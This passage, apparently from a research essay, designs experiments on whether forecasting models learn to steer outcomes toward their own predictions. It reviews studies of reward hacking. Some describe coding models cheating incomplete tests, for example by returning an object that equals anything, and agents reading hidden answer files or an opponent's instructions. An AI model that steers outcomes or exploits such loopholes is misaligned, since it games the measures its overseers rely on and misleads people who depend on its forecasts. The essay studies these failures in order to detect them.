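One model may learn more than another from the same log, so the experimenter can quiz each model after training with a longer version of the question suggested for the manufacturer. The quiz asks what share of films would succeed after forecasts of 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 100%. It should be given to a separate copy of the model, so that the original doesn't learn about its influence from the questions. At a slope of 0.8, the right answers are 12%, 36%, 60%, 84% and 92%. A model that hasn't learned about its influence would answer 60% each time.

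The experimenter can also tell another copy of the model the influence function and the scoring rule before asking for a forecast, so the copy doesn't need to explore. The copy might take this as a hint to exploit the function, so models in the no-influence control should receive an equally detailed statement that their forecasts have no effect.

| Quiz answers | Forecast before the model is told | Forecast after it is told | Likely explanation |
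|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Honest | Steers | It was honest because it didn't know |
| Wrong | Honest | Honest | Knowledge alone doesn't make it steer, provided it can work out the best report |
| Right | Honest | Steers | It knew, but didn't use the knowledge until someone raised it |
| Right | Honest | Honest | It knew and still didn't steer |
| Wrong | Steers | Steers | Training on scores taught it to steer without teaching it to describe its influence |

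Suppose the share of influence gain rises from 5% in the smallest model to 60% in the largest, but every model captures about 60% when given the function. The larger models would then have learned more about the function on their own, but would be no more likely to use what they know.

A right answer in the quiz doesn't prove that a model chose to be honest, because it may fail to act on that answer, as the models did in the hyperinflation forecasts. Schmied and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a task that didn't involve honesty. They asked the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate which button a standard exploration rule favoured and then to press it. The calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction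 gives 64% instead of 58%.)

To test whether the model generally fails to act on what it knows, the experimenter can give it a matching task without a forecast. The task could describe a dial that runs from 0 to 100, with a running cost that follows the same curve as the Brier loss, and ask the model to choose the cheapest setting. If the model turns the dial to 100 but announces 60% for the films, a general failure to act on what it knows is unlikely to explain its honest forecasts. If it also leaves the dial at 60, its honest forecasts may come from that failure.

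## Varying model size and compute

One forecaster may be more capable than another because it has more parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), has seen more outcomes, has trained on them for longer, or does more reasoning before each forecast. Any of these differences might change how much it steers, so the experimenter needs to vary each one in a separate set of runs, called a sweep, while keeping the others as constant as possible.

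An experiment can't vary model size while holding both training data and training compute fixed. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed. A model with four times as many parameters therefore needs about four times as much compute to train on the same films.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What else changes |
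|---|---|---|
| Parameters, from 1 million to 1 billion | Films, and passes over them | Compute rises with size |
| Outcomes, from 20,000 to 2 million films | Parameters and number of updates | Smaller sets repeat more often |
| Training compute, from 1 to 30 passes | Parameters and films | The model may memorise films |
| Reasoning, from 0 to 1,000 tokens per forecast | The trained model | Each forecast costs more |

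To check whether compute explains an effect of size, the experimenter can also train a smaller model on more films. Suppose a model with 256 million parameters steers and one with 64 million doesn't. Training the smaller model on four times as many films would take about as much compute as training the larger one. If the smaller model then steers too, size alone didn't cause the difference.

Experimenters can't cleanly separate outcomes from compute when they train with policy gradients. A stop-gradient model can train on old outcomes again, but a policy-gradient model learns from the scores of reports it would make now, so extra training also requires new outcomes.

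Training length matters because exploitation can appear late. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests that it could pass by cheating. Its success on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100. Sustained cheating began only around step 164, after which the cheating rate approached 65% and success on the full tests fell to 12%. An experimenter who stopped at step 100 would have missed the sustained cheating. The essay *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly describes a model that increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

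There is weak evidence that models exploit their scoring more when they reason for longer. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where models could score highly by unintended means. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploitation substantially, while a larger reasoning budget raised it only slightly. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would mix the effect of training with the effect of budget, so the experimenter should vary the token limit on a single trained model.

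### Tuning each size without selecting for steering

The best learning rate usually differs between small and large networks, so using the same rate for both can produce a false effect of size. For example, suppose two policy-gradient forecasters start at 60% with a slope of 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first reaches 100% after 13 average updates. At a rate of 0.02, the second reaches only 68% after 20 updates, with 11% of the influence gain. If the first were the large model and the second the small one, steering would seem to grow with size, although both would eventually reach 100%.

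The experimenter should try several learning rates at each model size in the no-influence control, where only accuracy improves the score, and keep the one that scores best. Choosing the rate by score in the influential version of the environment would select for steering. Honest learning is slower under strong influence, so those runs need more updates. A few runs at half and double the chosen rate will show whether the conclusion depends on it.

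Even well-tuned models will differ in forecasting skill, so the experimenter should compare them once after training on the same number of films and once at equal skill. Skill should be measured on copies of the models whose predictions had no influence on outcomes during training. The accuracy behind Krueger and colleagues' 60% threshold was not measured this way.

Suppose the smallest model needs 2 million films to reach a typical error of five points in the control, and the largest needs 100,000. Comparing them at equal skill gives the small model twenty times as many chances to learn that its forecasts affect outcomes, while comparing them at equal experience, after the same number of films, makes the large model the better forecaster. If the large model steers more in both comparisons, neither ordinary skill nor extra experience is a good explanation. If it steers more only at equal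 experience, the reason may be that it learns everything faster, including that steering is rewarded.

### A design with 720 runs

A reasonable first experiment on the film environment would use six model sizes, four algorithms, three influence conditions and ten seeds, for a total of 6 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 720 runs. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order of the films.

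The sizes could be 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 million parameters. The algorithms are stop-gradient training, the policy gradient, the decoupled policy gradient, and an outer loop that selects stop-gradient learners by score. The influence conditions are slopes of 0, 0.5 and 0.8.

A slope of 0.5 is convenient because it makes the expected loss linear in the report. The loss is 0.24 − 0.1d, where d is how far the report is above 60%. It falls all the way to a report of 100%, so there is no local optimum at 0% where a forecaster could get stuck. The influence gain is 0.04, and a report halfway from 60% to 100% captures exactly half of it.

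If each model trains on 2 million films at 50 tokens per film, or 100 million tokens, training the largest model takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. On a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, the 180 runs of one algorithm take about 68 hours in total.

| Part of the experiment | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Three algorithms that train one model per run | 205 |
| Outer loop with 20 learners per run | 1,365 |
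| Tuning: 5 learning rates, 2 seeds, 3 algorithms, 6 sizes | 68 |
| Total | about 1,640 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $4,900. Small networks often use a GPU inefficiently, so the real bill could be several times higher. Most of the money goes to the outer loop, because each of its runs trains a whole population. A laboratory with a smaller budget could skip the outer loop at the two largest sizes, which account for 94% of the loop's cost, and lose little evidence about the other algorithms. The matching outer loop that selects at random can run at the three smallest sizes for about 20 GPU-hours.

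The largest size takes three-quarters of the compute, but running only one or two seeds there to save money would leave the weakest evidence at the size where a change in behaviour matters most.

### Plotting every run

Suppose there are ten forecasters at each of four model sizes, and each announces either the honest 60% or an extreme 100%. If the number announcing 100% rises from none to three, five and eight across the sizes, the average announcement rises from 60% to 72%, 80% and 92%. A chart of those averages would look like gradual drift toward exaggeration, even though only the odds of a forecaster landing at the extreme have changed.

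Averaging the forecasts across runs also distorts the share of influence gain. At a slope of 0.8, three runs in ten capture all of the gain and the rest capture none, so the mean share is 30%. A single forecaster that announced the average forecast of 72% would capture only 17% of the gain. The experimenter should therefore calculate the share for each run and plot each share as a separate point.

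Trained networks often split in this way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. As models grew, the most common accuracy jumped suddenly, while the proportion of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size could have drawn a smooth curve or an abrupt one, depending on the seeds.

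The split between successful and failed runs appeared suddenly. Every run failed at the smallest sizes. Some runs first succeeded when the networks had three layers, or two "heads" (parallel attention units) per layer, but most still failed. For forecasters, the equivalent would be a size at which one run in ten steers, though the typical run doesn't steer until the models are much larger.

Larger language models showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, then retrained each 80 times on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at or above 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher.

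In a grammar task, larger models varied more from run to run. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100%, but some learned a wrong rule and scored 0%. Similarly, at a slope of 0.8, small forecasters might give muddled reports while large ones settle firmly on 100% or 0%.

A line on the chart joining runs with the same seed at different model sizes would be arbitrary, because the networks have different shapes and the shared seed doesn't meaningfully link them. The ratio of width to depth should stay roughly constant across the sweep, because Zhao and colleagues found a range on a counting task where wider networks did worse and deeper ones did better.

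Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of how often runs steer. If three of ten runs steer, the true chance could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If none do, it could still be as high as 26%. A test for two groups, such as the dip test that Zhao and colleagues used on their 80 runs, would often miss a real split among ten. But the three smallest sizes account for only 1.5% of the compute, so raising them from 10 seeds to 80 would add only about 11% to the total compute.

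### Telling a gradual rise from a threshold

For each algorithm and slope, the experimenter can fit a flat line, a sloping line and an S-shaped curve to the individual runs, with model size on a logarithmic scale. The S-shaped curve can be nearly straight or nearly a step, so it will almost always fit the six sizes at least as well as the others. The experimenter can compare them more fairly by fitting each one to five sizes, checking how well it predicts the sixth, and repeating this with each size left out in turn.

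The experimenter should also chart how many runs steer separately from how strongly those runs steer, because a change in either can produce the same average. If the number of runs that steer rises steadily with scale but their strength doesn't change, scale is raising the odds of learning to steer, whereas a steady rise in strength means that each forecaster exaggerates a little more.

A decline in average steering also needs to be checked run by run. In the counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Similarly, if average steering fell among larger forecasters, those that still steered might do so as strongly as before.

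The choice of measure can make a gradual change look like a threshold. In the table below, the announced forecast rises by eight points with each step up in model size.

| Size, in millions of parameters | Forecast | Share at slope 0.5 | Share at slope 0.8 | Above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | No |
| 4 | 68% | 20% | 10% | No |
| 16 | 76% | 40% | 26% | No |
| 64 | 84% | 60% | 46% | No |
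| 256 | 92% | 80% | 70% | Yes |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

An experimenter who recorded only whether forecasts exceeded 90% would report a sudden change between 64 and 256 million parameters. The share at a slope of 0.8 rises at every step but accelerates slightly. Only the share at a slope of 0.5 rises as evenly as the forecasts.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo raised this objection to claims that language models suddenly gain new abilities, arguing that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing measures. Zhao and colleagues tested the objection by replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, and the runs still formed two groups. A continuous measure therefore removes one source of false thresholds, but a real split between runs can still appear.

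### Predicting beyond the largest model

Extrapolation to larger models depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose the numbers of steering runs at the six sizes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 out of ten. For a model a thousand times larger than the largest, a straight line fitted to these counts predicts that 57% of runs will steer, while an S-shaped curve predicts about 95%. A curve that levels off at 30% would also fit. Six sizes with ten seeds each are too few to tell which curve is right.

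Every such prediction also assumes that nothing else changes with size. The larger model must learn from a similar number of outcomes, with an equivalent training method, and must not gain a new ability. If models below a billion parameters can't work out how readers would respond to a forecast they have never made, we can't use their results to predict what happens once a model can do this.

The experimenter can test a short extrapolation before relying on a long one. After training the five smaller sizes, they can record each curve's prediction for 1,024 million parameters, then train the largest models and compare the results. If a curve fails over this one fourfold step, there is no reason to trust it over five more.

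### Whether exploitation grows with capability elsewhere

Searches in October 2026 found no published study that varies model size among forecasters whose forecasts affect the outcomes. The closest evidence is on reward hacking, which is scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. Steering is a form of reward hacking if the designers wanted accurate forecasts.

Many researchers expect reward hacking to increase with capability, but experiments published in 2026 gave conflicting results about whether it rises or falls. In early support for an increase, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes and abilities on flawed rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true goal, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) assumes this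 trend and proposes that it occurs because simple scores leave out much of what people value and strong optimisation exploits those gaps.

The size comparison by Beigi and colleagues comes closest to showing a threshold. Their models were rewarded for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, which would pass any comparison with the right answer. After the same amount of training, the cheating rate was 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

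Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and the cheating rate itself depends on cut-offs, since a program counted as a hack only if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and no more than about 10% on the full ones. The 7-billion-parameter model also seems to be a base model, because its score of 0.62 for understanding the loopholes matches the paper's score for the base version. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.74, close to the 0.78 of the instruction-tuned 14-billion model, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from instruction tuning. The large difference between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is harder to dismiss.

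*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. A larger model from the same family judged the results. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

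At the largest size, 32 billion parameters, training on this reward still made 54.9% of the model's answers worse than before reinforcement learning. A reward that also checked answers against a reference reduced the hacking rate at every size, to 11.9% at 32 billion, but 26.4% of that model's answers were still worse.

In the same study, the effect of model size depended on the algorithm, so a sweep should test each size with each algorithm. The study compared three policy-gradient methods at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward given only for one exact refusal phrase. The hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and at 67–68% with RLOO, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO as size increased. DAPO therefore had a much higher rate than GRPO at the smallest size but the lowest rate of the three at the largest.

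Model size made almost no difference to reward hacking in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their models answered medical questions and earned reward when a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, judged that an answer met the items on a checklist. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of a model's newly gained credit three stronger judges all rejected. The share began near 39% and rose by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a stronger grader, the 7-billion-parameter model's share stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't trend upward, so improving the grader had a much larger effect than changing the model's size.

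*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared finished coding agents from several developers on 30 programming projects, from a tool of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests. Agents built on stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores shrank, but it never reached zero.

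Project length also had a large effect. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code length, though code length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. More attempts to improve a program didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

| Study | What varied | Measure | As capability rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters | Programs that pass weak tests and fail full ones | 8%, 48%, 65% |
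| Yao and colleagues | 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters | Answers that a judge classed as hacking | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1%, 18.3% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters | New credit that stronger judges reject | About 39%, rising by 25 points, at every size |
| *SpecBench* | General knowledge score, across different models | Visible minus hidden test score | Smaller gap |

### Why the studies disagree

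The studies disagree partly because they count different things. In SpecBench, an agent that memorises the visible tests has a large gap, and one agent did build a 2,900-line lookup table to do this. But an agent that honestly tries to connect the features and fails also has a large gap, so a smaller gap in stronger models may only mean that they write better programs. Treating a random guesser's 25% share as steering would be the equivalent error in the film test.

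Cheating can also require skill. The smallest model in Beigi and colleagues' comparison seldom recognised the loopholes when asked about them. A model that can't find a loophole looks honest, and one that can't do the honest task may look dishonest. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of cheating.

The studies also differ in when learning takes place. SpecBench tests finished agents, while the other three train each model on the reward it can exploit. In the film environment, giving new influential questions to a stop-gradient model resembles SpecBench, and training with policy gradients resembles the other three. A decline in one setup wouldn't contradict a rise in the other.

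SpecBench compares models from different developers with different training, so its trend across general knowledge scores can't isolate the effect of size. The other studies stay mostly within one model family, but each covers only three or four sizes.

For forecasting, the most important factor may be how much reward an honest model has left to gain. A programmer who does the job properly passes every visible test, so growing skill removes the reason to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in text games with planted loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the answer. Across most models and games, cheating increased as the game became harder. By contrast, a forecaster that announces the honest 60% could still win the whole influence gain, however skilled it is. This is a reason to doubt that the decline in SpecBench would carry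 over to forecasting. But in Yao and colleagues' study, the reward that favoured refusal also scored the wrong behaviour above the right one, and hacking still fell with model size.

A single measure of a model's tendency to exploit loopholes may not exist. Roth and colleagues recorded how often 12 models used each loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 opened the file in 10% of trials and read its opponent's private instructions in 60%. So a model's record on coding tests is poor evidence of what it would do when its forecast can influence the outcome.

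Testing too few sizes can also suggest a trend that doesn't exist. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured how much an estimate from 44 prompts understated a model's highest risk on a larger set. For Gemma 3 models, the worst understatement was a factor of 55 at 270 million parameters, 5 at 1 billion and 246 at 27 billion. Comparing only the first two would suggest that the estimates improve rapidly with size, while comparing only the last two would suggest the opposite. Across eleven models in total, neither the Gemma 3 nor the Qwen3 family showed a consistent trend.

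The effect of a training method can reverse at a larger model size. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took models they had taught to reward-hack and trained them to give consistent answers across samples and wordings. This reduced reward hacking in most runs but increased it in an exploratory test at 70 billion parameters. They ran five seeds for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and only one at 70 billion, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

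### Writing the decision rules in advance

Since the direction is uncertain, the experimenter should decide before training what each result would mean. The main quantity is the rise, which is the change in the share of influence gain from the smallest model to the largest. To calculate it, the experimenter corrects for the control, fits a line to all six sizes, and measures the change along that line.

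The precision of that estimate depends on how much runs of the same size differ. If the shares at each size have a standard deviation of five points, ten seeds give a 95% interval of about four points either side of the estimated rise. If three runs in ten steer fully and the rest don't steer at all, the interval is about 34 points either side. Forty seeds would narrow that to 17 points, and about 115 seeds would narrow it to 10. The 720 runs can therefore support a margin of ten points only if the forecasters at each size behave alike. The rules below use a margin of 20 points and count a run as steering if its corrected share exceeds 50%.

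| Hypothesis | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of scale | The whole interval for the rise lies between −20 and 20 points under every algorithm | A rise or fall of at least 20 points under any algorithm, with an interval that excludes zero |
| Gradual rise | A rise of at least 20 points, with an interval above zero, spread over three or more steps in size | The whole interval lies below 20 points, or the rise occurs in a single step |
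| Threshold | At most 1 run in 10 steers at one size and at least 7 in 10 at the next, and at an earlier size when influence is stronger | The number of steering runs climbs over several sizes, or the jump disappears with new seeds |
| Decline with scale | A fall of at least 20 points, with an interval below zero | The whole interval lies above −20 points |
| Depends on the algorithm | Stop-gradient shares stay within 20 points of zero at every size, while policy-gradient or outer-loop shares exceed 20 | The stop-gradient share rises by at least 20 points with no matching shift in the control |

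The first four hypotheses are again in their strong form, so a threshold found only with policy gradients would count toward the fifth.

If two model sizes were equally likely to produce steering runs, a jump from one run in ten to seven in ten would happen by chance about 2% of the time. With five pairs of neighbouring sizes, the chance of at least one such false alarm is higher. The experimenter should therefore rerun both sizes with new seeds whenever a jump appears, and test a size between them. If four runs in ten steer at 128 million parameters, the increase between 64 and 256 million is steep but gradual.

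Some results will not fit any row. An estimated rise of 15 points, give or take 34, is compatible with no effect, a gradual rise or a small decline, so the experimenter should report it as inconclusive. The next step would be to run more seeds at the existing sizes, because adding a larger model with only one or two runs would use more compute without resolving the uncertainty.

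## Running the test on language-model forecasters

The small networks in the film environment can learn about their influence only from their scores. A language model has already read many accounts of people reacting to forecasts, so it might steer outcomes before it receives any score. It also reads the question as text, so its forecast may change with the wording, and it may reason before answering. The experimenter therefore needs a world described in text and a way to separate what the model knows from what it is instructed to do.

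### A world with readers

Suppose the model reads a page about a film, with its budget, its director's record and the money raised so far. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, and the website shows only that number to 1,000 simulated readers. Each reader contributes if the number is above a personal threshold. The experimenter spreads the thresholds evenly from 0 to 100%, so an announcement of 70% brings in 70% of the readers. If the film's chance of success is 30% plus half the share of readers who contribute, then

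f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

This is the earlier film example with a slope of 0.5 and an honest forecast of 60%.

To remove the forecast's influence, the experimenter shows readers 60% regardless of what the model announces. Exactly 60% of them then contribute, and the film's chance stays at 60%. The model still reads the same page and is scored by the same rule. Readers who see no forecast should also behave as if they had seen 60%. Otherwise, a model that reported the film's chance if no forecast were published would look dishonest when it had only interpreted the question differently.

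The readers could be language models too, which would make their reactions more realistic, but the experimenter would then have to measure the influence function. Estimating the film's chance to within three points takes about 1,070 runs for each published forecast, or nearly 12,000 runs for the eleven forecasts from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Every forecaster should face the same reader model, because a forecaster from the reader's model family might predict its reactions unusually well. In a first test, the readers also shouldn't see the forecaster's reasoning, because a persuasive explanation could sway them and the film's chance would no longer depend only on p.

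### Markets where forecasts set the price

Economists have already run experiments in which language models' forecasts affect the outcomes being forecast. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) had six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for 50 rounds. The models earned more for smaller errors. In one market, the price was 20/21 × (average forecast + 3), plus a little noise, so higher forecasts raised it. In the other, it was 20/21 × (123 − average forecast), so higher forecasts lowered it. The researchers told the models which kind of market they were in.

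A forecast of 60 is the fixed point in both markets. When the models had a memory of at least three rounds and a high sampling temperature, their forecasts behaved broadly like those of human volunteers. They converged quickly, with some overshooting, in the market where high forecasts lowered the price, and slowly in the self-fulfilling market, where high forecasts raised it. The payments help to explain the difference. If all six models forecast 81 in the self-fulfilling market, the price is about 80 and each loses only 2% of the maximum payment. In the other market, the same forecasts produce a price of 40 and none of the models earns anything.

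This experiment can't reveal steering because the noise is equally large at every price. No forecast makes the market more predictable, so the fixed point, 60, is also the forecast with the best expected score. A small change to the noise would create an incentive to steer. If its variance fell from 4 at a forecast of 60 to 1 at a forecast of 81, moving everyone to 81 would cut the expected squared error from 4 to 2. The experiment also covers only two levels of capability, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.

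In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models trade in the market whose price they forecast, and receive five units of cash for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. An agent could therefore buy or sell to move the price toward its forecast. A test of whether forecasters steer outcomes through their announcements should rule this out by giving them no other way to act.

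### When forecasts change without influence

Merrill and colleagues provide the best evidence for what a no-influence control must detect. Their benchmark, ForecastBench-Sim, uses Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. Computer players start a game, then the researchers pause it at a chosen turn and convert its state into a report of about 350 lines. A language model reads the report and forecasts each civilisation's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies or overall score.

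Some questions are yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. Others require five values that divide the range of possible outcomes, from one with a 10% chance of being too high to one with a 90% chance. Merrill and colleagues scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier losses for every possible cut-off. An upper estimate that is a million too high produces a much larger CRPS loss than one that is ten too high, while the loss on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1.

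The 29 models came from seven providers and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. At the shortest horizon, more capable models gave better ranges, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42, as reported earlier, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The correlation was negative for the four quantities that often fall during a game and positive for the two that rarely do, but only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

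The epidemic task isolates what makes more capable models forecast worse. The researchers simulated 50 epidemics and showed the models 60 days of rising case counts as unlabelled numbers. Between days 70 and 149, a public-health measure cut transmission by 30–70%, and the models had to forecast up to 210 days ahead without knowing about the measure. More capable models did worse on this task but better in the control, where the numbers rose in a straight line and then dropped. They also did better when the drop was permanent, so the effect requires accelerating growth followed by a crash, not just a crash.

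In a comparison of four Llama 3.1 models on 100 new epidemics, the raw model's typical loss was about 22 times higher at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. Post-training multiplied the loss by at least ten in 41% of epidemics at the smaller size and 63% at the larger. The straight-line series in this comparison contained no crash, so only the earlier experiment can separate the effect of the growth's shape from the effect of the crash.

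Real measles epidemics gave a similar result. Across 1,339 seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, which the researchers hadn't selected for severity, the correlation was 0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.42 sixteen weeks ahead. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

Whether the more capable models forecast worse depends on the scoring rule. When Merrill and colleagues converted the game forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 under the Brier rule, against −0.51 for the same forecasts under CRPS. The more capable models' upper estimates were also better calibrated. Outcomes should fall below the 90% estimate nine times in ten, but they did so only 61% of the time on average, and more often for the more capable models. Those models set higher upper estimates, which were right more often but were penalized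 more when they were wrong.

A similar trend could easily appear in the film world. Suppose larger models extrapolate further from early pledges, so that three model sizes forecast 60%, 70% and 80% whether or not readers see the number. At a slope of 0.5, their shares of the influence gain would be 0%, 25% and 50%, which would look like a gradual rise in steering. In the control, the models would give the same three forecasts, so the corrected shares would all be zero.

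ForecastBench-Sim could be used to test whether forecasts influence outcomes, because a frozen game can be replayed. The experimenter would restart one game several hundred times, show the players a different forecast in each batch of runs, and record how often the predicted event happened in each batch.

A newer or more expensive model isn't necessarily a better forecaster. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without search, on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, Qwen2.5's Brier loss was 0.024 lower at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1, and the other Claude models didn't differ significantly in any comparison. The experimenter should therefore measure forecasting skill in the control rather than infer it from a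 model's name.

### How developers train forecasters

Most recent projects train models on questions whose answers are already known. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model writes several forecasts for each resolved Polymarket question, then learns to prefer the better ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead rewards a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier loss of each forecast.

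Later projects also train models to search for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active at a time) search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but the difference is too small to rank the two. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) uses historical share prices in the same way, and its trained 30-billion-parameter model beat every frontier model in the comparison. Before training, the models predicted gains in 69–76% of cases, although only 51% of the returns were positive. In a market that reacted to forecasts, this ordinary optimism could be mistaken for an attempt to steer prices.

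None of this training rewards a model for influencing the outcome, because the outcome was settled before the model answered. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that any model that maximises its training reward is an optimal forecaster, provided no information about the outcome leaks into the question. The proof applies to resolved questions, but not to forecasts that change their own outcomes.

Live training comes closer to the dangerous case. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a daily cycle in which three small open models searched the web and forecast 500 events due the next day. The system collected the outcomes the following evening, scored the forecasts by negative Brier loss and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days. Nothing suggests that anyone acted on these forecasts, so training had no apparent way to reward steering the outcomes.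 A service that published its forecasts before the events and then trained on the results could reward steering.

Whether training rewards self-fulfilling forecasts depends on which forecast the service publishes. Han and colleagues draw four forecasts per question, score them all on the same real outcome, and reinforce those that score better than the group's average. If the service published a fifth forecast, none of the four could affect the outcome, and training would favour honesty, as with the decoupled policy gradient. If it published one of the four, that forecast could score better by shifting the outcome toward itself. With a slope of 0.8, a published forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.08, compared with 0.176 for each of three unpublished forecasts of 60%. In a simulation, the experimenter can give each forecast its own copy of the film and its own readers, so that every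 forecast gets full credit for its influence.

Han and colleagues train with GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group, and this division could produce false steering. The Brier rule pushes a 60% forecast upward with strength 0.8 when a film succeeds and downward with strength 1.2 when it fails. Since 60% of films succeed, the pushes balance. But if the sampled forecasts lie close together, the division makes the two pushes equally strong. The upward pushes then outnumber the downward ones 60 to 40, and the forecast climbs toward 100% even when nobody reads it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for long enough may drift toward 0% or 100%, and this division is one possible cause. The experimenter should leave out the division and check that forecasts in the control settle at 60%.

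The test also needs a rule for scoring unreadable answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a strict rule, which gives them a loss of 1, and a soft rule, which gives them 0.25. The strict rule suits this test better because an honest forecast for the film has an expected loss of 0.24, so under the soft rule a model would gain almost nothing by giving a readable answer.

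### Four training histories

Each model size should enter the final test with four different histories.

| Training before the test | What steering in the test would suggest |
|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own (prompted only) | General training is enough to produce it |
| Resolved past questions | Training for accuracy generalised into steering |
| Films whose readers see a fixed number | Practice with the films and the answer format produced it |
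| Films whose readers see the forecast | The reward for influence taught it |

The models trained on past questions matter most for the broad claim about capability, because they test Hudson's worry that steering could arise when a model trained on history is used in a world it can influence. We can attribute their steering to forecasting practice only if they steer more than the prompted models do. All the models should come from one family and start from the same kind of post-training, given what Merrill and colleagues found with Llama.

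The test should then use kinds of influence that the models haven't trained on. If every training film had an honest forecast above 50%, steering always meant announcing a higher number, and a model might have learned only to exaggerate. The experimenter can give it a film with an honest forecast of 30% and a slope of 0.5. The score optimum is 0%, and announcing it lowers the film's chance to 15% and the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.15. A model that accounts for its influence would announce 0%. One that has learned to announce 100% would raise its loss to 0.35.

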